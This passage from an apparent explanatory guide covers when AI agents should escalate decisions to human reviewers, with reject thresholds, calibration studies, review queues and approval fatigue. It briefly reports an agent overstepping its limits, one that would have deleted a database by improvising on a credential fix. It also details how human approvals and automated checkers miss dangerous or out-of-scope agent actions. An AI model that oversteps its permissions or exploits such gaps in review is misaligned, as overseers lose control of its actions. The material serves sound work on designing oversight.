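Chow's rule assumes exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed that the rule does not give the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each category of answer. The retailer could use one threshold for paying refunds and another for refusing them. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* recommends setting the threshold from measured error rates when the probabilities are only estimates. A simple way is to calculate what each possible threshold would have cost on past cases with known outcomes,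 then choose the cheapest.

This approach can work even when the agent's ratings are wrong, provided they are in the right order. If the agent rated group C at 92%, B at 95% and A at 99%, a threshold of 94% would restore the best division. The approach can't help if the agent gives the same rating to cases it gets right and cases it gets wrong.

### How eight models choose between acting and escalating

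DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested what language models do when nobody imposes a threshold. They used eight models, two sizes or variants from each of four families (Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral). All eight are older than today's leading models, so a designer shouldn't apply the figures to a current agent.

The models had to predict real decisions that people had made: whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labeled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. A fifth dataset, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a robustness check. The models escalated at least 68% of the time on that dataset.

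In the main test, each scenario came with a *signal*, a sentence giving the accuracy of a simple statistical model on cases of that kind. One example was that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The language model made its prediction, then saw that prediction again and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers varied the accuracy in the signal to find each language model's *implicit threshold*, the accuracy at which a line fitted to its choices crossed 50% escalation.

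The thresholds were lowest for GPT-5-mini (53%) and the smaller Qwen model (56%), and highest for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B (both over 100%). A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half its cases even if it were certain to be right. Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold. For example, GPT-5-nano, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%.

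The researchers had not told the models what errors and reviews cost, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a retailer that replaced one model with another could drastically change how many cases it escalates, even if its instructions stayed the same. On the fitted line, GPT-5-mini would decide most of group C by itself.

To estimate the models' self-confidence, the researchers removed the signal and found which stated accuracy would have produced the same escalation rate. The models were overconfident in 201 of the 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). This measure is indirect because the researchers didn't ask the models for a probability. Averages hid much of the error. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but it was 38 points too low on one set of loans and 27 points too high on one set of comments. A retailer that checked only average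 calibration across all its requests could miss errors like these.

The researchers then tried to make the models' choices follow a stated cost ratio. They set the cost of an error at four times the cost of escalating, which puts the threshold at 75%, and counted how often each model made the choice with the lower expected cost.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
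| Cost ratio stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost ratio stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs hardly helped the Qwen model unless it was also allowed to reason. Even with the best combination, GPT-5-mini made the higher-cost choice about one time in eight.

Fine-tuning worked far better. The researchers trained the Qwen model on worked answers showing how to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly almost every time, including on the film ratings, which were not in the training data. When they removed the signal, its score dropped to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% at a cost ratio of four. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used a made-up accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

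Fine-tuning therefore taught the model to apply the formula without teaching it about its own accuracy. Ordinary software can apply the formula in a line or two of code, so a designer with a good estimate of p has little reason to leave the comparison to the model. Getting that estimate is harder, and the researchers supplied it in this experiment.

### Where confidence estimates come from

The easiest method is to ask the agent how likely it is to be right. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 difficult software tasks, using a second copy of the same model to judge the finished work. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated its chance of success at 73% on average but succeeded on 35% of tasks. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM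 Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks. It also reports that average success across five models fell from 28.6% to 27.0% as the methods for tracking uncertainty became more elaborate, so asking about confidence may slightly distract an agent from its work.

A designer can use past results to correct overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical rescaling reduced the calibration error, roughly the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, to 0.01. But rescaling doesn't help distinguish successes from failures. Given a random success and a random failure, the model would have rated the success higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After rescaling, most of its ratings would be close to 35%, which is accurate on average but of little use for choosing which cases to escalate.

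Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs before giving a probability reduced overconfidence but slightly more than doubled the cost per task. For Claude and Gemini, it also seemed to separate successes from failures slightly better, though with 100 tasks the improvement could be due to chance. For GPT, it only lowered all the probabilities.

Another method is to run the same case several times and measure how often the answers agree. It works with any model, but each extra run costs money. Agreement is also a poor guide to accuracy when the agent makes the same mistake every time, such as misreading a courier's code for "left with neighbour".

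Designers can also train a separate predictor on past cases with known outcomes. It might use the value of the order, the customer's history and the agent's stated confidence. The retailer's three groups are a crude version of this. Some predictors use the probabilities that a language model assigns to each word as it writes, but Shaikh notes that many commercial services don't provide these while the model is working.

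Training can also improve the probabilities an agent states. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small agent state its chance of eventual success at every step and penalised it by the squared gap between that number and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The expected penalty is lowest when the agent states its true chance of success. For example, an agent with a 70% chance can expect a penalty of 0.21 if it says 70%, and 0.26 if it says 92%. On simulated household tasks, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before.

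Most of Hathidara's gain came from recognising at the outset which tasks the agent would fail. Telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task remained difficult. Predicting which tasks will fail would still be useful to the retailer, since each request is a new task. A simpler method is worth trying first. In tests on recorded runs, a predictor that used only how many steps the agent had taken and how much it had written did at least as well as the trained confidence in two of three environments.

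### Escalating partway through a task

An agent that needs twenty steps to investigate a missing parcel could ask for help at any of them. Asking early avoids wasted work, but the agent might have answered the question without help in the next step.

Shaikh treats this as a problem of when to stop. At each step, the agent updates its estimated chance of success and compares it with a threshold. At the last step, the threshold is the helper's chance of being right minus the ratio of the cost of escalating to the cost of an error, which is equivalent to the retailer's rule for fallible reviewers. If the agent could only escalate or finish alone, the threshold would be higher at earlier steps, because finishing would incur the cost of all the remaining steps. But the agent can also take one more step and then decide again, which is valuable when steps cost little.

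In Shaikh's simulation, the best threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 for most of the task and jumped to 0.75 at the end. A rule that ignored the option of waiting escalated 68% of cases and got 93.4% right, while the best policy escalated 40% and got 96.0% right. A retailer that applied its final threshold at every step would similarly send reviewers many cases that the agent was about to resolve.

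Checking at every step also creates more chances to escalate. If each of twenty steps had an independent 1% chance of triggering a handover, 18% of tasks would go to a reviewer. *LEASH* (2026), a method for agents that operate computers, avoids this by setting its threshold from the most uncertain step in each past task. It also divides a fixed budget of escalations between a check at the start of a task and a later check. If the target is 10% of all tasks and the first check escalates 4%, the later check should escalate 6.25% of the remainder.

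Shaikh tested early escalation from the small model to the larger one on real programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks alone. When it could escalate, it handed over 37% of them, on average 29% of the way through, and the two models together solved 74.7%. The test used one fixed threshold, so it does not show whether the more elaborate schedule from the simulation works in practice. It also provides little evidence about escalating to people, who take longer to understand a half-finished case.

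Kaddour and colleagues had less success when they asked models for their confidence partway through a task. Confidence fell during 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's, but the drop was a poor predictor of the outcome. GPT's confidence dropped by about the same amount whether it succeeded or failed, and Claude's dropped slightly more on the tasks it solved (46 points on average) than on those it failed (38). Shaikh's estimates, in contrast, became better at separating successes from failures as the task progressed. The two studies used different models and tasks, but one likely reason for the difference is that Shaikh fitted the estimates to the outcomes of other tasks, while Kaddour and colleagues used the confidence the models reported.

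Sometimes the agent needs a fact more than a decision, such as which of two addresses the customer meant. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can keep searching for such a fact or ask a person. The best policy is to ask after a set number of failed searches, and that number rises with the penalty for interrupting someone. In one example, the agent asks immediately if the penalty is 1.5 units or less, after three failures if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

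### When the agent chooses whether to ask

When software enforces a threshold, the agent has no choice about escalating. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies an agent that does. At each step, the agent chooses to "play" (act alone) or "ask", and a person simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The person can change the action only if the agent asks and the person oversees. If the agent plays, its action goes ahead even if the person chooses to oversee.

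The paper's main theorem gives two conditions under which the person is no worse off when the agent gains by acting alone instead of asking. The first is that the two are in a *potential game*, meaning that whenever either side changes its own behaviour, its gain or loss equals the change in a single shared quantity. So if the agent gains by acting alone, the shared quantity has risen. The person's outcome is this quantity plus a remainder that depends only on the agent's behaviour. The second condition is that the remainder does not fall when the agent stops asking, so the person ends up no worse off.

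The second condition can fail if people benefit from being asked and the shared quantity doesn't already include that benefit. For example, a retailer may want its reviewers to see enough cases to stay in practice.

Designers can meet both conditions by giving the agent and the person the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that this makes the theorem almost trivial, because anything that helps one side helps the other equally. They also prove that if a safe way of working exists, there is a safe one that uses the least oversight, and neither side can reduce that oversight by changing only its own behaviour while staying safe.

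A real agent's incentives are difficult to match to the person's. Overman and Bayati allow for small differences, but the guarantee weakens quickly. If future rewards lose 1% of their value at each step, a change that benefits the agent could leave the person worse off by up to 400 times the largest private stake either has in a single step.

The researchers tested the idea on simulated office and household errands with vague instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock without saying which guests or for how long. A second language model played the person, and the researchers marked the risky steps and attached penalties to them before training. After training, the agent asked the person at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. A retailer would have to mark the risky steps itself, and it would still need hard limits in the payment system, because an agent that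 mistook a risky refund for a safe one would pay it without asking.

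## Matching escalations to the reviewers available

The cost threshold assumes that a reviewer is always free. Reviewers work fixed hours, and when they are busy, each extra escalation delays the cases behind it. The $4 price of a review doesn't include that delay, so a fixed threshold sends people too many cases on a busy day and too few on a quiet one.

### What fifteen reviewers can handle

Group C produces 1,000 escalations a day, which take 100 hours to review at six minutes each. Fifteen reviewers on eight-hour shifts supply 120 hours, so they are busy about 83% of the time and can decide at most 1,200 cases a day. If a storm disrupts deliveries and 1,300 cases arrive, 100 are still waiting at the end of the shift.

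One such day does little harm, because the next ordinary day has room for 200 extra cases. But if every day brought 1,300 cases, the backlog would reach 1,000 after ten days. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where errors are costly, uses Little's law to calculate the average wait by dividing the backlog by the rate at which reviewers finish cases. Here the wait would be 1,000 divided by 1,200, or five-sixths of a working day, and it would keep growing.

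Limited capacity also changes some earlier advice. Splitting group B by whether the customer sent a clear photograph identified 500 more cases worth escalating, for a saving of $2,400 a day. Those cases would bring the work to 150 hours, and the retailer would need 23 reviewers to keep them about 83% busy. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour, based on $4 for six minutes, the eight new reviewers would cost $2,560 a day, including their idle time, and the saving would shrink to $1,840.

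Small changes to the agent can greatly change how many reviewers are needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. On 10,000 requests a day, that difference would be 960 reviews, or 96 hours of reviewers' time. False alarms also take up reviewers' time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a 1% false-alarm rate, which produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. If the retailer added a fraud check with that rate to group A, the check would send reviewers about 70 needless cases a day, which would fill most of one person's shift.

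### Why waits grow before reviewers run out of time

Cases arrive unevenly, so some have to wait even when the reviewers have enough hours in total. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a review team as a single server with cases arriving at random. The average wait before a review starts is

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × S,

where S is the average length of a review, ρ is the load (the share of time the reviewer is busy), and c² measures how much reviews vary in length. If c² is 1, the middle factor disappears, and the total time from arrival to decision is S/(1 − ρ).

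| Load on one reviewer | Total time, in multiples of the review time | With six-minute reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 12 minutes |
| 80% | 5 | 30 minutes |
| 90% | 10 | 1 hour |
| 95% | 20 | 2 hours |
| 100% or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Going from 80% to 95% means only 19% more work, but each case takes four times as long.

The retailer can avoid much of this waiting by having all fifteen reviewers draw from one queue, since a case then waits only if all of them are busy. At 83% load, the standard formula for a shared queue gives an average wait of about one minute, compared with 30 minutes if each reviewer had a separate queue. At 95%, the shared queue's average wait is about six minutes. But sharing cannot help once the load passes 100%, and it helps less when only some reviewers are qualified to decide a case.

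### Escalating less as the queue grows

In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) developed a rule that takes the review queue into account. In their model, an AI immediately keeps or removes each social media post and can also send it to a reviewer, who may reverse the decision. Strictly speaking, these are supervised decisions, because the AI's choice stands while the post waits for review, but the same reasoning applies to escalated decisions.

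For each new post, the rule works as follows:

1. Estimate the loss from leaving the post to the AI. This is r_k × ℓ_k, where r_k is the expected loss per period for posts of type k, assuming the AI makes the better of its two choices, and ℓ_k is the number of periods for which people will view the post.
2. Estimate the delay that a review would cause. The rule uses Q_k(t), the number of posts of the same type already waiting at time t.
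3. Send the post for review only if β × r_k × ℓ_k ≥ Q_k(t). The weight β puts the two quantities on a common scale. Lykouris and Weng set it to 1/√(Kℓ_max), where K is the number of types and ℓ_max is the longest lifetime.

When a reviewer becomes free, the system weights the length of each post type's queue by how quickly reviewers handle that type. It then picks the type with the highest weighted length and gives the reviewer the oldest post in that queue.

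One of their simulations shows how selective the rule is. Half of text posts are harmful and each lasts 10,000 periods, while 95% of videos are harmful and each lasts 1,000. If a harmful post does one unit of damage per period, and wrongly removing a good one does the same damage, r is 0.5 for texts and 0.05 for videos. With two types, β is about 0.007, so the left side of the rule is about 35 for a text and 0.35 for a video. The rule therefore admits texts as long as no more than 35 are waiting, but admits a video only if no other video is waiting.

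Lykouris and Weng compare policies by their *regret*, the average loss per period beyond that of an idealised benchmark with the same review capacity. In one case they construct, one post arrives every period and the reviewer needs two periods, on average, to check it. If the AI decides everything, regret is at least r₁ℓ₁/2, because the reviewer could have checked half the posts but checked none. If every post goes to the reviewer, regret is at least r₁ℓ₁/6. The queue grows until each post's lifetime ends before its review starts, and sending every post to the reviewer is then no better than leaving every decision to the AI.

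Their queue-aware rule has regret at most of order √(Kℓ_max) relative to a benchmark that must review each post in the period it arrives. If posts lasted four times as long, the bounds for the two simple policies would quadruple, but the bound for the queue-aware rule would only double. They also prove that no fixed rule of this kind can improve on the square-root growth in every setting.

A fixed threshold has no such protection. In the worst case, every post that arrives falls just outside it, so reviewers sit idle while the AI makes mistakes they could have caught. At other times, too many posts qualify and the queue overflows. Lykouris and Weng simulated a team that repeatedly fell from nine reviewers to two. Their rule kept regret close to zero, while five policies that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted its admissions to the number of reviewers on duty.

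*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models, using a moving threshold. The system escalates a question only if the model's accuracy on questions of that kind is below 1 − M(b)/c_e, where c_e is the cost of an error. M(b) is the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra future delay it causes when b cases are already waiting. The threshold falls as the queue grows, and the system escalates nothing when the queue is full.

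In their main experiment, an error cost 1 and a review cost 0.25, so a threshold based on those two costs alone would be 75%. Each waiting case also cost 0.03 per round, and an expert was available in only 35% of rounds. Under these conditions, their formula gives a threshold of at most about 69%, even when the queue is empty.

The refund agent could use the same rule. Suppose that at a busy time one more escalation delays other customers, at a cost of $4. The full cost of a review is then $8, and the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.80. If the delay costs $8, the threshold is 0.70, and escalating an average group C case only breaks even.

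Saketos and colleagues tested a method that learns the model's accuracy from completed reviews, using two Qwen models on two sets of mathematics questions and one of medical questions. The method generally beat those that ignored the queue by a wide margin when experts were scarce, but had no such advantage when experts answered immediately. Learning the accuracy mattered as much as accounting for the queue. On the medical questions, when all 20 of a model's attempts agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A policy that treated the level of agreement as the probability of being right had at least 20 times the regret of the best method on those questions.

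Both papers assume that reviewers never make mistakes, so the retailer would still have to subtract their error rate, as before. The rules also suit only cases that the agent is allowed to decide. The agent should not close accounts even when the review queue is full, so the retailer should reserve review time for account closures before setting the threshold for refunds.

The retailer could also spend more on the agent at busy times. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) models a customer-service chatbot that resolves more cases when its operator spends more on each one, so fewer reach the human queue. Running the refund agent a second time on a missing parcel might cost a few cents, far less than a review.

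### Choosing which case goes to whom

If reviewers can't reach every case, they should start with those where each minute of review prevents the most loss. With accurate reviewers, a typical group C review takes six minutes and prevents an expected loss of $12 (30% of $40), or $2 a minute. Suppose a complicated dispute takes 15 minutes to review, a mistake costs $90 and the agent is right 80% of the time. Reviewing it prevents a larger expected loss, $18 (20% of $90), but only $1.20 a minute, so the group C case should go first.

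On the day with 1,300 escalations, leaving 100 typical group C cases to the agent would lead to about 30 mistakes and cost $1,200. If the retailer could pick out 100 cases on which the agent is 85% accurate, the cost would be $600.

Reviewers also differ in skill. The best reviewer should get the cases where their advantage over the others is largest, which aren't always the hardest cases. Suppose a senior reviewer gets 95% of missing-parcel cases and 90% of damage disputes right, while a junior gets 90% and 70%. There are equal numbers of each type of case, and each reviewer has time for half the total. If the senior takes the disputes, the pair gets 90% of all cases right. If the senior takes the parcels, the pair gets 82.5% right, because the senior is 20 points better than the junior on disputes but only five points better on parcels.

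Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best assignment always gives each case to whoever has the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a *shadow price*, a penalty for using that person's limited time. A shadow price of ten points for the senior reviewer would produce the right division here. The senior would score 85 on parcels, below the junior's 90, but 80 on disputes, above the junior's 70.

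With a larger team, software can work out the assignments. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, did this for bank account applications flagged by a fraud model. Their system estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each application. An optimisation program then divides the batch, such as a day's cases, among the analysts and an automatic classifier without exceeding anyone's workload limit. The limits can change from day to day without retraining, which is useful when people work part-time or are ill.

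In tests with nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. The main alternative gave each case to the most suitable analyst who still had room, which can use up a specialist's time before the cases that need it arrive. The method was significantly better in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, it was not clearly better than even random assignment, so a retailer should check that its estimates of individual skill are good enough before relying on them.

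Alves and colleagues also warn that a system like this could send a skilled analyst the hardest cases, making their record look worse than a colleague's. They suggest periodically giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which allows a fair comparison and provides new data on each person's accuracy.

### When nobody answers

Ranking by value can leave a low-value case waiting indefinitely, so every escalation also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if the deadline passes. The simplest rule is to hold the case until somebody answers, but the delay can also cause harm.

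On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's self-driving cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, and slow responses added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) describes videos of some cars stopping before crossing and others stopping in the middle of an intersection, where drivers had to swerve around them.

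The power cut made many cars send requests at the same time, so staffing for average demand would not have helped. A car can wait safely for an answer when parked at the kerb, but not in an intersection. Waymo temporarily suspended the service, then began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. With that change, the cars handle more crossings autonomously. Waymo did not report how often a person's answer had changed what a car did, and without that figure one can't judge how much safety the checks provided.

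The retailer has more time, and it can choose a different rule for each kind of request:

| Request | Deadline | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a doubtful refund of up to $100 | 24 hours | Pay it, within a daily cap |
| Refuse a refund | 24 hours | Hold it, tell the customer and move it to the front of the queue |
| Close a suspended account | 2 days | Lift the suspension and leave the account open |
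| Pay a refund to a different card | 24 hours | Refuse, and tell the customer how to reach a person |

Under the first rule, silence counts as approval, so people can only veto an escalated decision. That is acceptable for small refunds, but a fraudster who discovered the rule could flood the queue with claims and wait for the deadline. The daily cap limits the loss from such claims. Refusals are different because the retailer may owe the customer a human decision. A reviewer who reaches an old request also needs current information, since the missing parcel may have arrived in the meantime.

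Deadlines determine how much night cover the retailer needs. Suppose all fifteen reviewers work from nine to five and 250 of the day's 1,000 escalations arrive outside those hours. The team starts with 250 cases waiting and, if new ones arrive steadily, catches up at about half past one. That delay is fine for a refund with a 24-hour deadline. If customers needed answers within the hour, the retailer could move four of the fifteen shifts to the other sixteen hours, with two people on duty at a time. Those two would be busy 78% of the time, and cases would wait about nine minutes on average. The eleven reviewers on the day shift would be busy 85% of the time.

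An emergency route also needs its own staff. *Flow-by-Flow* lets submissions bypass the ordinary limit after an identity check, but notes that a second queue will form if more people use the route than the checkers can handle.

### Signs of overload

The age of the oldest waiting case is the most direct sign that escalations are arriving faster than reviewers can handle them. But it can stay low while review gets worse, because people under pressure work faster. Fifteen reviewers could clear a queue of 1,500 cases in a day by spending 4.8 minutes on each instead of six.

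Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can happen without anyone being careless. In their model, checking one case delays all the others, so a sensible reviewer checks a case only if its risk of error exceeds θ/(κK). Here θ is the value of the reviewer's time, which rises with congestion, κ is how effectively checking finds errors, and K is the loss from a missed error. In one example, making risky cases more common lengthened the queue and raised this threshold from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer would have checked a case with a 25% risk of error before the change but not after it. This is a model's prediction, but it gives managers a good reason to watch review times as closely as waiting times.

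Hurried reviews can add to the workload, because missed errors create more work later. Cutting reviews from six minutes to four would save the retailer 33 hours on 1,000 cases. But if 70 more mistakes got through and each led to a half-hour complaint, the same team would spend 35 hours on the complaints.

A rising approval rate is another warning sign. Since the agent is right on about 70% of group C cases, attentive reviewers should reject roughly 30% of its proposals. If they start approving 90%, either the agent has improved, the cases have become easier or the reviewers have stopped looking closely. If review times fall as well, the last explanation becomes more likely.

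*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking these signs along with the escalation rate and how many planted errors reviewers catch. It also proposes a fixed limit on reviews per person and a required response when the load exceeds it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that without such a limit, approval fatigue can make a safeguard that escalates 500 actions a day less safe than one that escalates five.

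The retailer might set the budget at 68 cases per reviewer per day, which would fill 85% of an eight-hour shift. When it expects to exceed that, it could first lower the threshold for small refunds, then call in trained staff from other departments. If the queue still grew, the retailer could slow the agent's intake and tell customers that disputed refunds will take two days.

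## Making human review of escalated cases effective

Reviewing group C costs $4,000 a day, and each of the agent's 300 daily mistakes there costs $40, so reviewers have to correct at least 100 of them, or one in three, for review to break even. If they corrected only 13.6%, they would save about $1,630 a day, and the retailer would be better off letting the agent decide.

Reviewers can also introduce mistakes. If they wrongly rejected 5% of the 700 correct proposals, the 35 new mistakes would cost $1,400 and use up most of that saving.

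The 13.6% is the share of dangerous commands that people caught in a large experiment on approval prompts. The calculation shows how little an approval step can help, but it isn't a forecast for refund disputes, which are a different task.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users to approve most commands before it ran them. In August 2026 the company made "auto mode", in which a second model checks the agent's actions, the default on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared this checker with people.

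Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, where the agent asked them to approve its commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the request. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

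The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The checker blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than the checker did alone, so on this task human review added almost nothing.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The checker's rate did not change. Approval fatigue probably explains much of the decline, although the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. But fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because even fresh testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

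The experiment has several limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Each person faced only one dangerous command, so the results show little about how consistent any individual is. Anthropic sells the checker and doesn't report its false-alarm rate in the experiment. That rate matters because a checker that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

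In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the checker still missed 11% of the commands. Checkers may also do much worse when an action is merely outside the user's request. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that the checkers in three widely used coding agents wrongly approved between 54% and 93% of such actions.

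People do better in some settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and spent only about eight seconds on each decision.

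Two differences could explain much of the gap between the studies, though neither study tested this directly. Unwanted actions were common in Yan's simulation, and participants read a plain description of each one instead of a line of code. Refund reviewers are in a similar position, since almost a third of group C proposals are wrong and the files are in ordinary language. They might therefore catch far more than 13.6%, provided the retailer doesn't exhaust them.

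### Asking fewer, larger questions

According to Anthropic, people in ordinary use approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. One possible explanation is that people think harder about a few large questions than about many small ones.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of inattention by itself, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe. The experiment is more informative because the researchers knew the right answer. Users' settings also suggest impatience with the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have used a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

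The 39% suggests that people read plans and feel free to object. But a developer may reject a safe plan because they want a different design, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans would have caused harm, or how many harmful ones users approved. A plan may also leave out the dangerous step. At PocketOS, a plan to "fix the credential mismatch" would have looked sensible, and the agent would still have deleted the database if it improvised as it did. A fair test would randomly assign users to approve either plans or single actions, and include the same harmful step in both.

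Yan's study suggests that reducing the number of prompts is not enough to make review effective. One group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They received 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when prompted, they approved two thirds of the unwanted actions. Yan recruited some of this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

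Asking people to confirm an agent's work only at the end is not ideal. In an experiment with 48 participants, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirmation at intermediate points cut task completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. These results don't show that people caught more harmful actions.

When several cases depend on the same fact, the retailer can ask a reviewer to establish that fact once. If 40 customers report missing parcels from one delivery van, a reviewer could spend half an hour finding out what happened to the van instead of six minutes on each claim, which would save three and a half hours. However, a wrong answer would affect all 40 refunds rather than one, and could cost $1,600.

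### When the agent's advice changes the reviewer's judgement

A reviewer may read a file carefully and still give too much weight to the agent's answer. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, cites an experiment on this in its report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. The report treats such findings as a reason to doubt that a person's presence makes a decision less automated.

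*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In 2023, the researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a trust game, and the professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen had performed.

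About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

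Gaudeul and colleagues don't attribute this to automation bias. Participants often ignored the advice, even though most would have earned more by always following it. The researchers call this *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm. The advice still shifted the overall pattern of choices. People can therefore reject an AI's advice often enough to lose much of its benefit and still be influenced by its bias.

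The experiment used small sums and simplified profiles, so the size of these effects may differ in a real bank. But its lesson applies to refunds. If the agent were too suspicious of customers from certain postcodes, each refusal might look reasonable by itself, and reviewers could approve them all without noticing the pattern. To detect it, the retailer would have to compare outcomes between groups of customers, including in the cases that reviewers decided. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), also recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

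### Whether reviewing wears away the ability to review

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". One part of this is approval fatigue, which a break may cure. Lost skill is more serious, because a new employee who only checks the agent's conclusions may never learn to investigate a case. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which developers train agents on people's approvals. If the retailer trained its agent on approvals from reviewers who caught 13.6% of group C errors, it would teach the agent that the other 259 mistakes a day were correct.

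The best reply is that people will learn to direct their attention to where it matters, just as they learned when to trust search engines. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt its agents more often is some evidence for this. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI, and several said they deliberately checked important work more closely than trivial work.

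Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions within a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Some support comes from the main experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants readily identified faulty work when a check visibly failed, but they often missed defects that passed the checks, and remained confident when they did. People may adapt well only to risks they can see.

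The claim about lost skill is harder to judge. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on self-reports and research into other kinds of automation. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that empirical research on oversight consists largely of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. A decline within one session doesn't show how a reviewer's skill changes over a year.

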